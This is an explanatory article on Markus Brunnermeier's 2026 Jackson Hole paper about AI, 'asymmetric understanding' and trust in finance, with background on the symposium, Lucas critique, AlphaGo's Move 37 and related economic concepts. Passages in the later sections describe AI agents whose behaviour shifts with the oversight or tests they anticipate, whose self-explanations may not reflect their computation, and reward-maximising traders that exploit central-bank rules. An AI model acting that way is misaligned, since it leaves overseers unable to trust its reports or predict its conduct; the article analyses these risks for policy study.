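# Markus Brunnermeier's 2026 Jackson Hole paper on AI, understanding and trust in finance

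## The paper, its author and the Jackson Hole meeting

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* is a paper by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier about what AI could do to trust, market prices and central banking. He presented it on 29 August 2026 at the Jackson Hole Economic Policy Symposium, a yearly meeting of central bankers and economists in Wyoming.

Brunnermeier starts from the observation that nobody can personally check every auditor, doctor or bank, so people trust experts and the institutions that license them, inspect them and punish them when they cheat. He argues that this works because humans, however much their knowledge differs, describe the world in terms that other humans can follow. AI agents could upset this arrangement. They learn from a vast record of human writing and behaviour, which may let them predict how people will respond, while people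 may have no reliable way to predict them. Brunnermeier calls this "asymmetric understanding". He expects it to weaken trust in experts and make prices harder to interpret. He also expects it to put central banks at a disadvantage, because market participants would understand them better than they understand the market. He advises preparing early, with simpler rules and a separate venue where humans can still trade if the AI-driven market fails.

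### The symposium

The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank, has run the symposium in Jackson Hole since 1982. It invites central bank governors from around the world, academics, finance officials and a few reporters. A discussant criticises each paper before the general discussion. The Fed chair normally gives a speech, which traders follow closely. In 2020, Jerome Powell used his to announce that the Fed would let inflation run moderately above 2 percent after periods below it.

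Academic papers get less attention than that, but the people who could act on them are in the room. The best-known example is by Raghuram Rajan, the economist who discussed Brunnermeier's paper. In 2005, as chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, he presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the same symposium. He warned that new financial products and the way firms paid their managers were encouraging managers to take risks that rarely materialize but are ruinous when they do. Several listeners dismissed the warning. The financial crisis that began two years later made the paper famous, and Brunnermeier cites it in his own.

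The 2026 theme was "Financial Innovation: Implications for Payments and Policy", and Brunnermeier's Saturday slot was called "Financing Innovation". Rajan, now at the University of Chicago, replied with his own slides, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*. He summarised the argument, raised "selective concerns" about the analysis and then discussed the policy suggestions.

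### A working outline

The title page fairly describes the paper as "Working outline v014a". Brunnermeier says he is sketching policy implications "in a speculative way" for an adverse scenario he wants central banks to be ready for. He attaches no probability to that scenario, and the paper is not a forecast of disaster. He also thinks the advantages of AI, including cheap financial advice, better fraud detection and sharper supervision, likely outweigh the dangers.

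The paper contains very little mathematics. Brunnermeier defines understanding verbally, with a precise version in a footnote, and uses some notation for an interest-rate rule, but he builds no model and derives no theorem. He lists the formal theory as work still to be done. For evidence, he relies on other people's experiments. He acknowledges the limits of that evidence when he calls for a measure of the gap between what AI systems understand and what society understands, so that the race between them can be "tracked rather than merely asserted". The definitions and economic mechanisms can still be judged on their merits, but the paper does not establish how large the effects would be or how soon they might arrive.

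Brunnermeier was revising the paper close to the deadline, since it discusses an incident report that the UK AI Security Institute published on 4 August. He thanks Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, and then thirteen people for comments and discussions. This is consistent with his expectation that AI will be useful.

The Kansas City Fed has posted v014a on its website. Brunnermeier's own research page lists the paper without a date and swaps two words of the title, giving "the New Brave World in Finance". The Kansas City Fed usually publishes proceedings containing the final papers and a record of the discussion some months after each symposium, so the wording and perhaps some of the arguments may still change.

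### How the audience took it

Ann Saphir opened her 31 August report on the meeting for Reuters with the possibility that the Federal Reserve might hold two news conferences, one for humans and one for machines. The paper mentions this idea in part of one sentence, as a partial remedy. Saphir also puts the argument more strongly than the written paper does. In her account, AI will soon be able to predict with near certainty what central bankers will do, before they know it themselves. Brunnermeier gives no date in his main argument and doesn't claim that degree of certainty.

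Brunnermeier may have spoken more boldly than he wrote. One of his slides includes a prediction by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that within a decade no human will understand the financial system. On the same slide, Brunnermeier complains that his fellow economists debate what AI will do to jobs and growth, while research on finance and money treats it as a standard financial innovation.

The rest of the meeting somewhat supported his point. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chairman, gave an optimistic account of AI in his keynote the day before. Saphir reports that his big questions were whether it would raise productivity across the economy, when, and what would happen to workers. He called AI "potentially a new factor of production", alongside labour and capital. Strategic behaviour by AI traders was not among the questions she quotes.

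Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, welcomed the paper as a contribution to discussion without endorsing its conclusions. She told Reuters that AI and financial innovation bring real opportunities along with some risks, such as an increase in illicit activity, and that papers which "help frame stark alternatives" can feed a robust conversation. According to Saphir, Collins and other central bankers at the meeting were paying more attention to near-term matters. Much of the talk was about the market fallout from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's buybacks of government debt and about Warsh's move to a franker style of communication. Other papers covered stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency) and how to regulate them.

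Saphir noticed a sharper conflict. Warsh and many of his counterparts dislike large central bank balance sheets and direct intervention in credit markets, but Brunnermeier's scenario might push central banks towards both. It might also lead them to say less, just as the Fed chairman was trying to speak more plainly.

The talk also has an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The entry, *Princeton Economist Warns of AI Risks to Financial Markets at Jackson Hole* (2026), has a summary written by an AI system. It records a plausible future hazard and notes that no harm has yet occurred.

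### Brunnermeier and the European Central Bank

Brunnermeier directs Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance and is known for explaining how markets go wrong even when the people in them are intelligent. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), he and Dilip Abreu asked why professional traders do not burst a bubble as soon as they spot it. In their model, traders notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows how many noticed earlier. No trader can bring the price down alone, so each has a reason to ride the bubble a little longer, and it can continue even after enough traders know about it to end it. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), he and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds had in fact held technology stocks heavily as prices rose, and had cut their holdings of many of them before those stocks fell.

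His best-known work on liquidity, the ease with which traders can sell an asset or borrow against it, is *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), written with Lasse Pedersen. They describe a spiral in which traders lose money, lenders ask them for more collateral, the traders sell assets to raise it, and the sales push prices down and cause new losses. In *The Resilient Society* (2021), he distinguished the ability to withstand a shock from the ability to recover after giving way, and argued that societies should care more about recovery.

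Brunnermeier returns to both interests in the AI paper. He argues that human traders who cannot tell why a price has moved will hesitate to bet against the move, so they stop steadying the market. He also judges the transition to AI largely by whether society can bounce back from the early setbacks.

He may soon be able to act on such ideas. On 17 November 2026, Germany nominated him as chief economist of the European Central Bank, according to The Irish Times' *Germany nominates Markus Brunnermeier to succeed Philip Lane as chief economist* (2026). The nomination is part of a deal with France that would give the bank's presidency to Pablo Hernández de Cos of Spain. The chief economist presents the economic analysis on which the bank bases its interest-rate decisions.

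On 26 November the eurozone countries agreed to recommend Brunnermeier for the ECB's Executive Board, together with Hernández de Cos and Laurence Boone of France, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone countries agree to nominate Spain's Hernandez de Cos* (2026). The European Council, made up of the EU's national leaders, makes the formal appointment after consulting the European Parliament and the ECB's Governing Council. António Costa, the European Council's president, expects the appointment in December. In early December Brunnermeier was still a nominee. If appointed, he will serve a single eight-year term, which is the rule for every board member according to the Council of the EU. The appointment would not by itself make him chief economist, because the board divides the portfolios among its own members. The German finance minister said Brunnermeier could not start before June 2027, as reported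 in Nieuws.nl's *Duitse minister* (2026).

### Four terms

Brunnermeier wrote for central bankers and assumes some knowledge of economics. His argument relies mainly on four ideas. The everyday examples here do not come from his paper.

**Asymmetric information** means that one party knows facts the other does not, while both describe the world in the same terms. The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox slips when the buyer doesn't, but the buyer would understand the problem if told about it. George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how this can drive good products out of a market. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers will offer about $7,000, the average. Owners of good cars will refuse to sell at that price, so only the bad cars will remain, at $4,000. A mechanic's inspection or a warranty can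 repair the market by giving buyers the missing information, which they already know how to use.

**The principal-agent problem** arises when one person, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe. For example, a builder paid by the hour has little reason to hurry while the homeowner is out. She can agree a fixed price, visit unannounced or hold back the last payment until the roof no longer leaks, but these remedies all depend on her understanding what she sees. Brunnermeier argues that a principal who delegates to AI may be unable to interpret what audits and spot checks show, because she cannot see the decision rule itself. With a human agent, what she cannot see is the agent's effort or private knowledge.

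**A reaction function** is a rule that links what happens to what someone does about it. Take a father who refuses sweets twice and gives in at the third request. His daughter needs no access to his thoughts. Once she has worked out the rule she asks three times, and the rule now works for her. Central banks have reaction functions too. A famous one, which Brunnermeier does not use, comes from the economist John Taylor (1993):

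i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation, and y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 2 percent and y at zero, the rule gives a rate of 4 percent. If inflation rises to 3 percent, the rate goes to 5.5 percent. A trader who knows the rule can sell bonds as soon as the inflation figure comes out, before the central bank meets. This usually helps the bank, because the sale raises long-term interest rates, which is part of what the bank is trying to do. The rule becomes a problem when a trader can arrange events to profit from it, as the daughter does. Markets as a whole also have a reaction function, and Brunnermeier fears that AI-equipped traders will know the central bank's reaction function while the central bank no longer knows theirs.

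**An AI agent**, in his usage, is an AI system that acts with authority someone has delegated to it. The term describes a role, not a type of machine. A chatbot that lists flights is only giving information, but it becomes an agent if a traveller gives it her card and lets it rebook a cancelled flight.

Brunnermeier distinguishes two designs that can fill the role. The first is the language-model agent, which can work from a request like "get me home by Friday, nothing too early". At its core is a neural network, a mathematical function fitted to huge amounts of human text during training, and the instructions and tools around the network shape what the agent does. The second is a program that maximises an explicit objective. A Q-learning trader, for example, estimates by trial and error how much profit each action will eventually bring in each situation, and then favours the action with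 the highest estimate. If the traveller gave such a program the single goal of the lowest fare, it might book her a trip with three connections and an overnight wait in an airport, because the objective did not include comfort. Brunnermeier thinks misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what people intended, arises most naturally in this second design.

Brunnermeier's claim that AI can predict people rests mainly on language models and the human record they learn from. The other half of his thesis is that AI can use strategies people fail to see coming, and his main example is AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself. An AI trader that could both predict people and surprise them would fit his scenario best, but evidence about one kind of system does not automatically apply to the other.

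## What the paper means by understanding

Brunnermeier compares what AI systems and people understand, so he needs a definition that applies to both. He begins with the idea of a map. In his account, people and machines find their way through a complicated world with a simplified picture, which he calls a representation. It covers the situations that can arise, the causes at work and the actions available. Under his Definition 1, an agent understands something, relative to a particular question, if its representation gives an answer that no further correct detail about the underlying causes would change.

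Economists call such detail microfoundation, meaning an account of a large-scale pattern in terms of the people or parts that produce it. A forecaster of consumer spending could add detail about households, then about the psychology of each shopper, then about brain cells. Brunnermeier doesn't think the forecaster has to go that far. Understanding how people behave in the aggregate doesn't require modeling the 80 billion neurons in each of 8 billion heads. The forecaster can stop when more detail would make no difference that matters to her.

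A footnote gives the precise version. A question Q fixes three things:

- a, the quantity or relationship that one wants to know
- 𝓘, the set of interventions and changes of regime under which the answer has to hold
- ε, the tolerance, which is the largest gap between two answers that still counts as no gap

A representation M then amounts to understanding for Q if

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every correct refinement M′ of M and every intervention i in 𝓘. (The letter i stood for an interest rate in the Taylor rule; here it stands for an intervention.) The term a(M, i) is the answer that M gives when intervention i happens. M′ is M with correct detail added. The double bars measure the distance between the two answers, which for single numbers is just the size of the difference.

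### A worked example and the Lucas critique

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. An analyst at a central bank finds from past data that a one-point cut in the short-term interest rate lowers ten-year bond yields by 0.40 points. Her tolerance for error is 0.05 points. A colleague builds a finer model that includes what bond traders expect. In his model, the ten-year yield is roughly the average short-term rate that traders expect over the next ten years. Under the bank's current policy rule, traders expect a cut to last a little over four years, so a one-point cut lowers the yield by 0.42 points. The bank is now considering a new rule of reversing every cut after a year. Traders who know this will expect lower short-term rates for one year out of the ten, so the same cut will lower the yield by only 0.10 points.

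The two models' predictions of what a cut will do under the present rule differ by 0.02 points, which is within the analyst's tolerance. Under the new rule they differ by 0.30 points, six times her tolerance, so her model fails. She made no mistake with her data, but the relationship she measured depended on traders' expectations, which the new rule changes. Her model would have been good enough under either rule if she had only wanted to know whether yields would fall.

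Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), examined the large forecasting models of his day, which had roughly this form:

next period's economy = F(y, x, θ) plus chance shocks

Here y is the present state of the economy, x is policy and other outside forces, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, they changed x and held θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect policy to be. He therefore replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule. A new rule changes both policy and how people respond to it. He accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence about what a new policy would do.

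One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by implicitly assuming that firms expected it to be permanent. If firms expect the credit to come and go, they have a strong reason to buy equipment while it lasts. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the estimate for a permanent credit, though he thought a better treatment of delays in investment would lower the figure somewhat.

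The best-known application is to inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level, so they mistake some general inflation for demand for their own goods and produce more. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than sellers expected:

output gap = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

For illustration, suppose k is 2 and sellers expect 2 percent inflation. Inflation of 3 percent then raises output by 2 percent. An economist who fitted a line to data from such years would conclude that 5 percent inflation raises output by 6 percent. But once sellers expect 5 percent inflation, it no longer raises output.

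The usual remedy is to keep adding microfoundations until the model rests on goals and constraints that stay the same when policy changes. Brunnermeier thinks that AI agents will prevent this, because economists cannot read their goals. The remedy was not entirely secure before AI either. Herschel Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports a finding by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that it is open to the Lucas critique too. For example, traders who have seen a central bank change its rule once may allow for another change, and a model that treats the new rule as permanent will then mispredict their behaviour. Grossman proposes modelling the policymakers' choices as well.

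### What a representation contains

Brunnermeier lists at least three elements of a representation built on microfoundations. It needs a vocabulary for possible situations and actions, which for a bond trader includes rate hikes, rate cuts and meetings at which the central bank leaves rates unchanged. It also needs causal links, such as the effect of an inflation report on the next rate decision and of that decision on bond yields. And it needs compressed categories, because no trader can think through every possible sequence of economic news. The trader instead groups thousands of sequences into a category such as "the economy is overheating" and ignores their differences.

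Brunnermeier's example is the board game Go. A human expert and a machine work with the same board and rules, so they have the same vocabulary and causal links. But Go has far too many positions for either to examine them all. Human experts rely on learned concepts and look ahead selectively. AlphaGo searched possible continuations, using trained systems that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Its categories could therefore differ from the experts', which is why its Move 37 could look like a mistake to professionals.

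Brunnermeier compares thinking to tracing a route on a map, and understanding to having the right map. He argues that centuries of experience with human behaviour have taught us how detailed the map must be for a given question, but we have no such experience with AI agents.

### Friedman, Woodward and de Regt

A footnote distinguishes Definition 1 from three older ideas. The one most familiar to economists is Milton Friedman's 1953 defence of "as if" models, in which he argued that a theory's assumptions may be unrealistic if its predictions are accurate enough. In one of his examples, an expert billiard player plays as if he had solved the equations of motion. In addition to accurate predictions, Brunnermeier requires an answer that holds under the interventions the question covers.

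The tree example shows what this adds. Friedman's hypothesis that leaves behave as if they could move instantly correctly predicts that they are generally denser on the sunny side. But it also predicts that if somebody turns a potted tree half way round, the dense side will switch at once, when in fact the tree has to grow new leaves. This would not have embarrassed Friedman, who held that a hypothesis must come with a description of the circumstances in which it works, and that "accurate enough" depends on the purpose. These conditions resemble the 𝓘 and ε of Definition 1. He and Brunnermeier disagree mostly about how much we can learn from past predictive success about an intervention that nobody has tried, and on that question Lucas's argument supports Brunnermeier.

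James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) that a successful explanation identifies factors that would change the outcome if we intervened on them, and shows how the outcome would vary. He takes the ability to answer a range of such what-if questions to be both necessary and sufficient for explanation. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but changing the reading by hand wouldn't cause one, so Woodward concludes that the reading doesn't explain the storm.

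Brunnermeier claims that his standard is stricter than the one in Woodward's 2003 book, because it also requires correct what-if answers to stay the same when someone adds deeper detail. The contrast with Woodward's later work is weaker. In *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), Woodward considers a pigeon that pecks at red targets. If we know that a target is red, learning that it is scarlet does not help us predict whether the pigeon will peck. He calls the exact shade conditionally irrelevant, by which he always means irrelevant to a particular outcome. This idea is very close to Definition 1. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for cases in which some finer details matter and others do not. The bond example is such a case, since the answer depends on traders' expectations but not on the state of their neurons.

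Brunnermeier's account still differs from Woodward's on what it takes to have an answer. Richard Feynman had helped to create the quantum theory that governs electrons, and superconductivity presumably follows from that theory in principle. Yet in the mid-1950s he said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. Woodward thinks Feynman was right, because an explanation must show how the result depends on its causes, even if humans cannot follow it. If someone "holds" every answer that follows from her representation, including those she cannot work out, then Feynman did understand superconductivity. Brunnermeier does not settle whether she holds such answers.

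The third comparison is with Henk de Regt, who treats understanding as something scientists do. According to his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on a theory they find intelligible. One way a theory can be intelligible is if scientists can see its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For instance, a chemist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that whether a theory is intelligible depends on context and can change over time.

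de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, goes on to argue that understanding is a skill and does not require a true theory. Brunnermeier agrees about truth, but he leaves out the skill. In his definition, understanding depends only on how well a representation suits a question. This lets him apply one test to a central banker and to a piece of software without deciding whether software has skills or a mind.

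### Problems with the definition

Definition 1 can be used to show that someone has failed to understand, but never that she has succeeded. A single correct refinement was enough to refute the analyst's model for the policy question, but her success on the forecasting question is provisional because another refinement might overturn it. A central bank therefore can never be certain that it understands the market, and Brunnermeier accepts this limit.

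Brunnermeier says less about which refinements are correct, though the formal condition depends heavily on the word "correct". Suppose a trader believes that the phases of the moon determine interest rates. A refinement adds detail to his model, but no amount of detail will make it correct. Read literally, the condition then has no correct refinement to test him against, so he passes by default. Brunnermeier surely doesn't intend this. The natural fix is to compare the trader's answers with those of any correct and more detailed account of interest rates, whether or not it builds on his own. But economists disagree about which detailed accounts are correct. One may add households that plan decades ahead and another households that follow rules of thumb, and the two economists can reach different answers about the same policy. In practice, the bank may have to change its rule and see how yields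 respond.

Stable, correct answers may also not be enough for understanding. A printed tide table gives the time of high water at a harbour, and more physics would change that time by a few minutes at most. Under Definition 1, anyone who relies on the table seems to understand when high water will come. de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) would object that understanding, unlike explanation, requires a subject who understands. Brunnermeier could answer that the table stops working as soon as the question includes an intervention, such as building a barrier across the harbour mouth. That is a good answer for an ordinary table, but it fails for a table long enough to cover every intervention in the question. To exclude such a table, he would also have to require the causal links and compressed categories he describes elsewhere, because the formal condition concerns only answers.

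How much this matters depends on how Brunnermeier uses the word "understanding". If an AI trader can reliably predict a central bank's moves, the bank has a problem whether or not the trader "really" understands it. One of Brunnermeier's slides quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying of AI systems, "These things do understand", but the strategic part of the argument doesn't depend on Hinton being right. That question matters more when people have to interpret one another's reasons.

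### Shared and common understanding

Brunnermeier defines shared understanding separately. Two parties have it when their representations are similar enough for each to interpret and evaluate the other's categories and causal claims. He gives the example of two bond traders who agree about what moves bond yields but disagree about the central bank's next decision, because they have seen different information or attach different probabilities to the outcomes. When one says the next move will be a hike, the other knows which event she means, even if he thinks it unlikely.

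Two parties can share an understanding in this sense and both be wrong. If both traders rely on the analyst's figure of 0.40 points, they will understand each other but be wrong about the new policy rule. A shared vocabulary is also not enough for understanding. Brunnermeier cites Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Two parties may even face the same set of possible events but divide it up in ways that do not translate. A contract between them would then fail, because a clause written in one party's terms would have no equivalent in the other's.

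Shared understanding becomes common understanding when both parties know they share it, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Suppose the traders are considering a bet on whether the next move will be a hike, and both assume that a meeting with no change in rates doesn't count as a move. They share an understanding of the bet. But if she suspects that he would count such a meeting, she may refuse to bet or insist on spelling out the terms, even though they agree and a short conversation would clear up her doubt.

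Much of economics assumes common understanding. Under this assumption, traders may hide things from each other, but they lack only information, like the buyer of a used car. Brunnermeier argues that communication, monitoring and contracts can reduce this kind of ignorance, though not remove it, and that financial institutions grew up around those tools.

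## Asymmetric understanding

Common understanding works in both directions. Each trader can interpret what the other says and make a reasonable guess at what the other will do. Brunnermeier's central concept covers cases in which this works in only one direction. Under his Definition 2, understanding between two parties is asymmetric, for a given class of questions, if both of these conditions hold:

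- One party understands, by the test of Definition 1, how its counterpart will respond to the relevant situations and interventions.
- The counterpart's best available representation of that party fails the same test, so the counterpart systematically misreads it.

In a hypothetical example, an AI trading program understands a central bank's rate decisions, but the bank misreads the program's trades. The program predicts the decisions to within 0.05 points, and further detail about the people on the rate-setting committee would not change its predictions by more than that. The bank has noticed that the program buys bonds whenever rates fall, but does not know that it buys because past cuts came in series. When the bank announces a single cut and rules out another, the program sells, and bond yields rise, though the bank expected them to fall.

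The advantage covers only the questions in the class. The same bank may know far more than the program about a struggling lender whose books its examiners have just read. Brunnermeier accepts that people keep tacit, local, private and up-to-date knowledge that training data may lack. He therefore sets aside a stricter version of the concept, in which one party's representation "nests" the other's, so that the first party understands everything the second does and more. One question about the struggling lender that only the bank could answer would rule out nesting.

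Brunnermeier introduces the idea informally, and more loosely than in Definition 2, by saying that one party anticipates the other more reliably than the reverse. Rajan put similar wording on his slides. This version makes asymmetry a matter of degree. Suppose the program foresees nine in ten of the bank's decisions and the bank foresees six in ten of the program's trades. On the looser version, that is asymmetric understanding. Under Definition 2, which sets a threshold, it depends on whether nine in ten is good enough for the purpose, and a firm that stakes all its capital on one decision may want better odds.

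### Why people would misread AI agents

Brunnermeier gives his reasons for expecting AI agents to gain this advantage in several places. Put together, they form an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents learn human categories from human text, and self-play can give them strategies that no human has shown them.
2. People cannot translate the agents' decision rules into human concepts.
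3. The agents adapt, so people cannot rely on past outcomes as a substitute for translation.
4. Therefore people systematically misread AI agents, while the agents understand people.

Human text is a good source because much of it comes from institutions that have to document and explain what they do. A language model can learn how a central bank tends to reason from its published speeches, minutes and forecasts. Brunnermeier borrows from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who described understanding another person as a "fusion of horizons". Between people and AI, the fusion would be one-way, because AI has learned from humanity's writings but people have no comparable access to its representation of the world. Self-play adds strategies from outside the human record. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go, without any human games, and overtook its predecessor AlphaGo in three days.

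Translation fails because of non-explainability, the lack of a faithful account, in human concepts, of why an AI system decided as it did. Engineers can record the numbers that pass through a neural network, but they often cannot turn the record into a reliable explanation of a complex decision. If a model rejects a loan application, the bank may be able to tell the applicant that, say, an extra $5,000 of income would have changed the result. That helps the applicant but doesn't show how the model weighed income against everything else. The bank could also ask the model for its reasons, but the answer would be another output of the model and may not describe the computation behind the decision.

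The asymmetry lasts only if the agent is non-explainable, because people with an adequate translation of its decision rule would stop misreading it. The unreadable party must also understand the other. A faulty program that places orders at random is a black box, but it understands nobody. When two AI traders cannot read each other, Brunnermeier calls this mutual non-understanding. This causes some trouble for his own scenario, because he describes the strategies of AI traders as "mutually illegible" but also expects these traders to understand the whole system, themselves included, better than the central bank does. An AI trader that can read the bank but not its rivals understands only part of that system.

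People can also manage without a translation when they have a reliable record of results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could trust the record because the drug's effects stay the same whether or not it is being tested. An AI agent's behaviour may change, even in response to the tests. A bank that approves a trading program after a profitable year therefore has weaker evidence about the coming year's results than a doctor has about a drug's effects after a clinical trial.

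The conclusion is still broader than the premises support. Nobody can reliably predict the next move of a modern Go program, yet any amateur can predict that she will lose to it. Similarly, a central bank may have no idea which trades AI agents will make and still know that they will take a riskless profit if its policy offers one. Definition 2 allows for this, since it applies to one class of questions at a time. The argument is more convincing for questions about particular moves than for questions about overall results.

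### Move 37

Brunnermeier's most frequent example is AlphaGo's five-game match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built AlphaGo to play Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the developers first trained the program on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself.

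On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge. Conventional teaching held that a stone there would let the opponent take too much territory along the side, and professional commentators thought the move was a mistake. Google later put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes considering his reply, according to Cade Metz (2016) in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*. He lost the game. Lee had thought AlphaGo was merely a calculating machine, but he said the move changed his mind.

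Brunnermeier argues that both conditions of Definition 2 were met when AlphaGo played the move. The experts' best account of the position led them to misread a strong move as a mistake. He says AlphaGo understood the game because its valuation of the move proved robust.

But Definition 2 concerns understanding the counterpart's responses, and a player can understand Go without understanding Lee. A perfect player in a winning position would choose moves that win against any reply, without needing to predict which one Lee would choose. AlphaGo had some basis for predicting human play because it had learned from human games, but it could still be wrong about Lee. In game four, he played a 78th move that Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo put its chance of winning at 70 percent at that point, but it answered badly and lost. The match is good evidence that experts could misread AlphaGo,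 but much weaker evidence that AlphaGo could predict their play.

Move 37 did not confuse the experts for long. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo and then advised its developers. Metz writes that Fan Hui did not know what to make of the move for about ten seconds, then saw how it fitted with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played. Other experts came to see its logic too. In Brunnermeier's terms, a translation had become available and the asymmetry dissolved.

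It disappeared only for that move, however. Later in the same game, commentators also took AlphaGo's move 167 for a blunder. The developers had built AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it would choose a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. People who knew this could understand a class of moves that looked slack. Players also kept learning from the program. Lee (2024) notes in *8 years later* that they have used it to look for new moves, strategies and ideas.

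### "Even in principle"

In his introduction, Brunnermeier writes that someone dealing with an AI agent cannot, "even in principle", interpret its decision rule in the concepts she has. Definition 2 requires much less. It refers to the counterpart's best available representation, and he explains that the misreading can persist only while the decision rule remains non-explainable in practice. Experts eventually understood Move 37, so if his concept required interpretation to be impossible in principle, his favourite example would not illustrate it.

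Research on interpreting neural networks could reduce the asymmetry if a translation is merely missing, but could not remove it if translation is impossible in principle. Even a missing translation may arrive too late, since a central bank that has to decide before markets open on Monday cannot use an explanation published months later. Most of Brunnermeier's scenario needs only this kind of delay, so he could drop "even in principle" without losing much, though he would then have to accept that the asymmetry may shrink as methods improve. Rajan lists two things that might help: making models more interpretable, and constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles.

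### Neighbouring ideas in economics

In the principal-agent problem, the principal cannot observe a human agent's effort or competence (his "type"), whereas with an AI agent the hidden element is the decision rule. A human agent shirks to avoid effort, and a good contract makes shirking less attractive. In Brunnermeier's account, an AI agent goes wrong because its designers specified its reward incompletely, so there is no shirking for a contract to deter.

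Asymmetric understanding makes audits less useful. Suppose a bank checks 100 loans that an officer approved and finds that he skipped the income check on ten of them. The bank understands this behavior and can expect him to repeat it when nobody is looking. If a model approved the loans, all 100 files may look sound, but the bank still cannot tell what rule produced the approvals or how it would apply to an unusual applicant.

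Self-reports also lose value. Economists have ways of getting people to reveal what they know about themselves. If an insurer offers one policy with full cover at a high price and another with a large deductible at a low price, careful drivers will tend to choose the deductible. Under the revelation principle, any outcome such an arrangement can achieve can also be achieved by one in which participants do best by truthfully reporting their type, such as how carefully they drive. Brunnermeier thinks this doesn't help with AI agents because, in his view, they have no type to report. Their explanations come from the same opaque process they are supposed to describe, and the agents have no built-in incentive to make them accurate.

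Unawareness means never having considered a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. A trader who has never considered that an exchange might close for a week will not prepare for it. Economists have studied contracts in which the principal foresees events that the agent does not. With AI, the principal may be the one who overlooks something, but unawareness alone does not determine who can predict whom. The concept also fits Move 37 poorly, since everyone watching knew the move was legal but misjudged its value.

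In models of causal misperception, people share the same list of variables but are wrong about how they are connected. A trader may believe that high bond yields cause inflation, when in fact expected inflation raises yields, and a better-informed trader can profit from her mistake. Because both theories use the same variables, someone could diagram them together and show her which causal arrow is wrong. Brunnermeier intends "asymmetric understanding" to describe cases where one party's theory can't be translated into the other's terms in this way.

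Level-k models describe players who understand a situation the same way but reason about it to different depths. In a well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects random choices, with an average of 50, picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way picks 22. The second player can predict the first player's choice, but the first misreads the second because he expects random choices.

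Brunnermeier acknowledges that level-k players meet both conditions of Definition 2, even in its nested form, yet he describes their understanding as symmetric. His definition therefore includes a case he wants to exclude. It also includes a hedge fund whose human managers understand their rivals well and keep a simple strategy secret. The managers could explain the strategy in five minutes, but until they do, the rivals' best available account of the fund may be systematically wrong. He could exclude both cases by adding a condition that an explanation from the better-placed party would not help.

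Such a condition might exclude Move 37 too. Brunnermeier argues that if AlphaGo had only reasoned a few levels deeper on a map it shared with the experts, they would have recognised the move's logic as soon as they traced it. Fan Hui needed about ten seconds to see the logic, which suggests the move was not far off his map. He had already spent months working with AlphaGo, so other players may have had more to learn.

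### Goals that economists cannot read

AlphaGo's goal was easy to state, so people who knew it could understand moves that looked slack. Economists rely on similar knowledge when they answer the Lucas critique by deriving behaviour from stable goals. An economist modelling a pension fund can assume that it aims to have enough money to pay its pensioners, and work out how it would invest under any interest-rate rule. She knows enough about people and pension funds to regard that goal as stable.

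Brunnermeier argues that an economist studying an AI agent could not tell whether she had found a stable goal. The agent's goals are in the network's numerical weights, in a form that nobody can translate. Its behaviour also changes with its instructions, retraining, setting and the oversight it anticipates. Even the developers' stated goal can mislead her. He imagines a trading system trained to earn high returns for the risk it takes, on data from decades in which interest rates fell. Long-dated bonds did well throughout, so the system may simply learn to hold them. An economist who assumes that it pursues high returns will predict its behaviour well until interest rates rise, when her model will fail.

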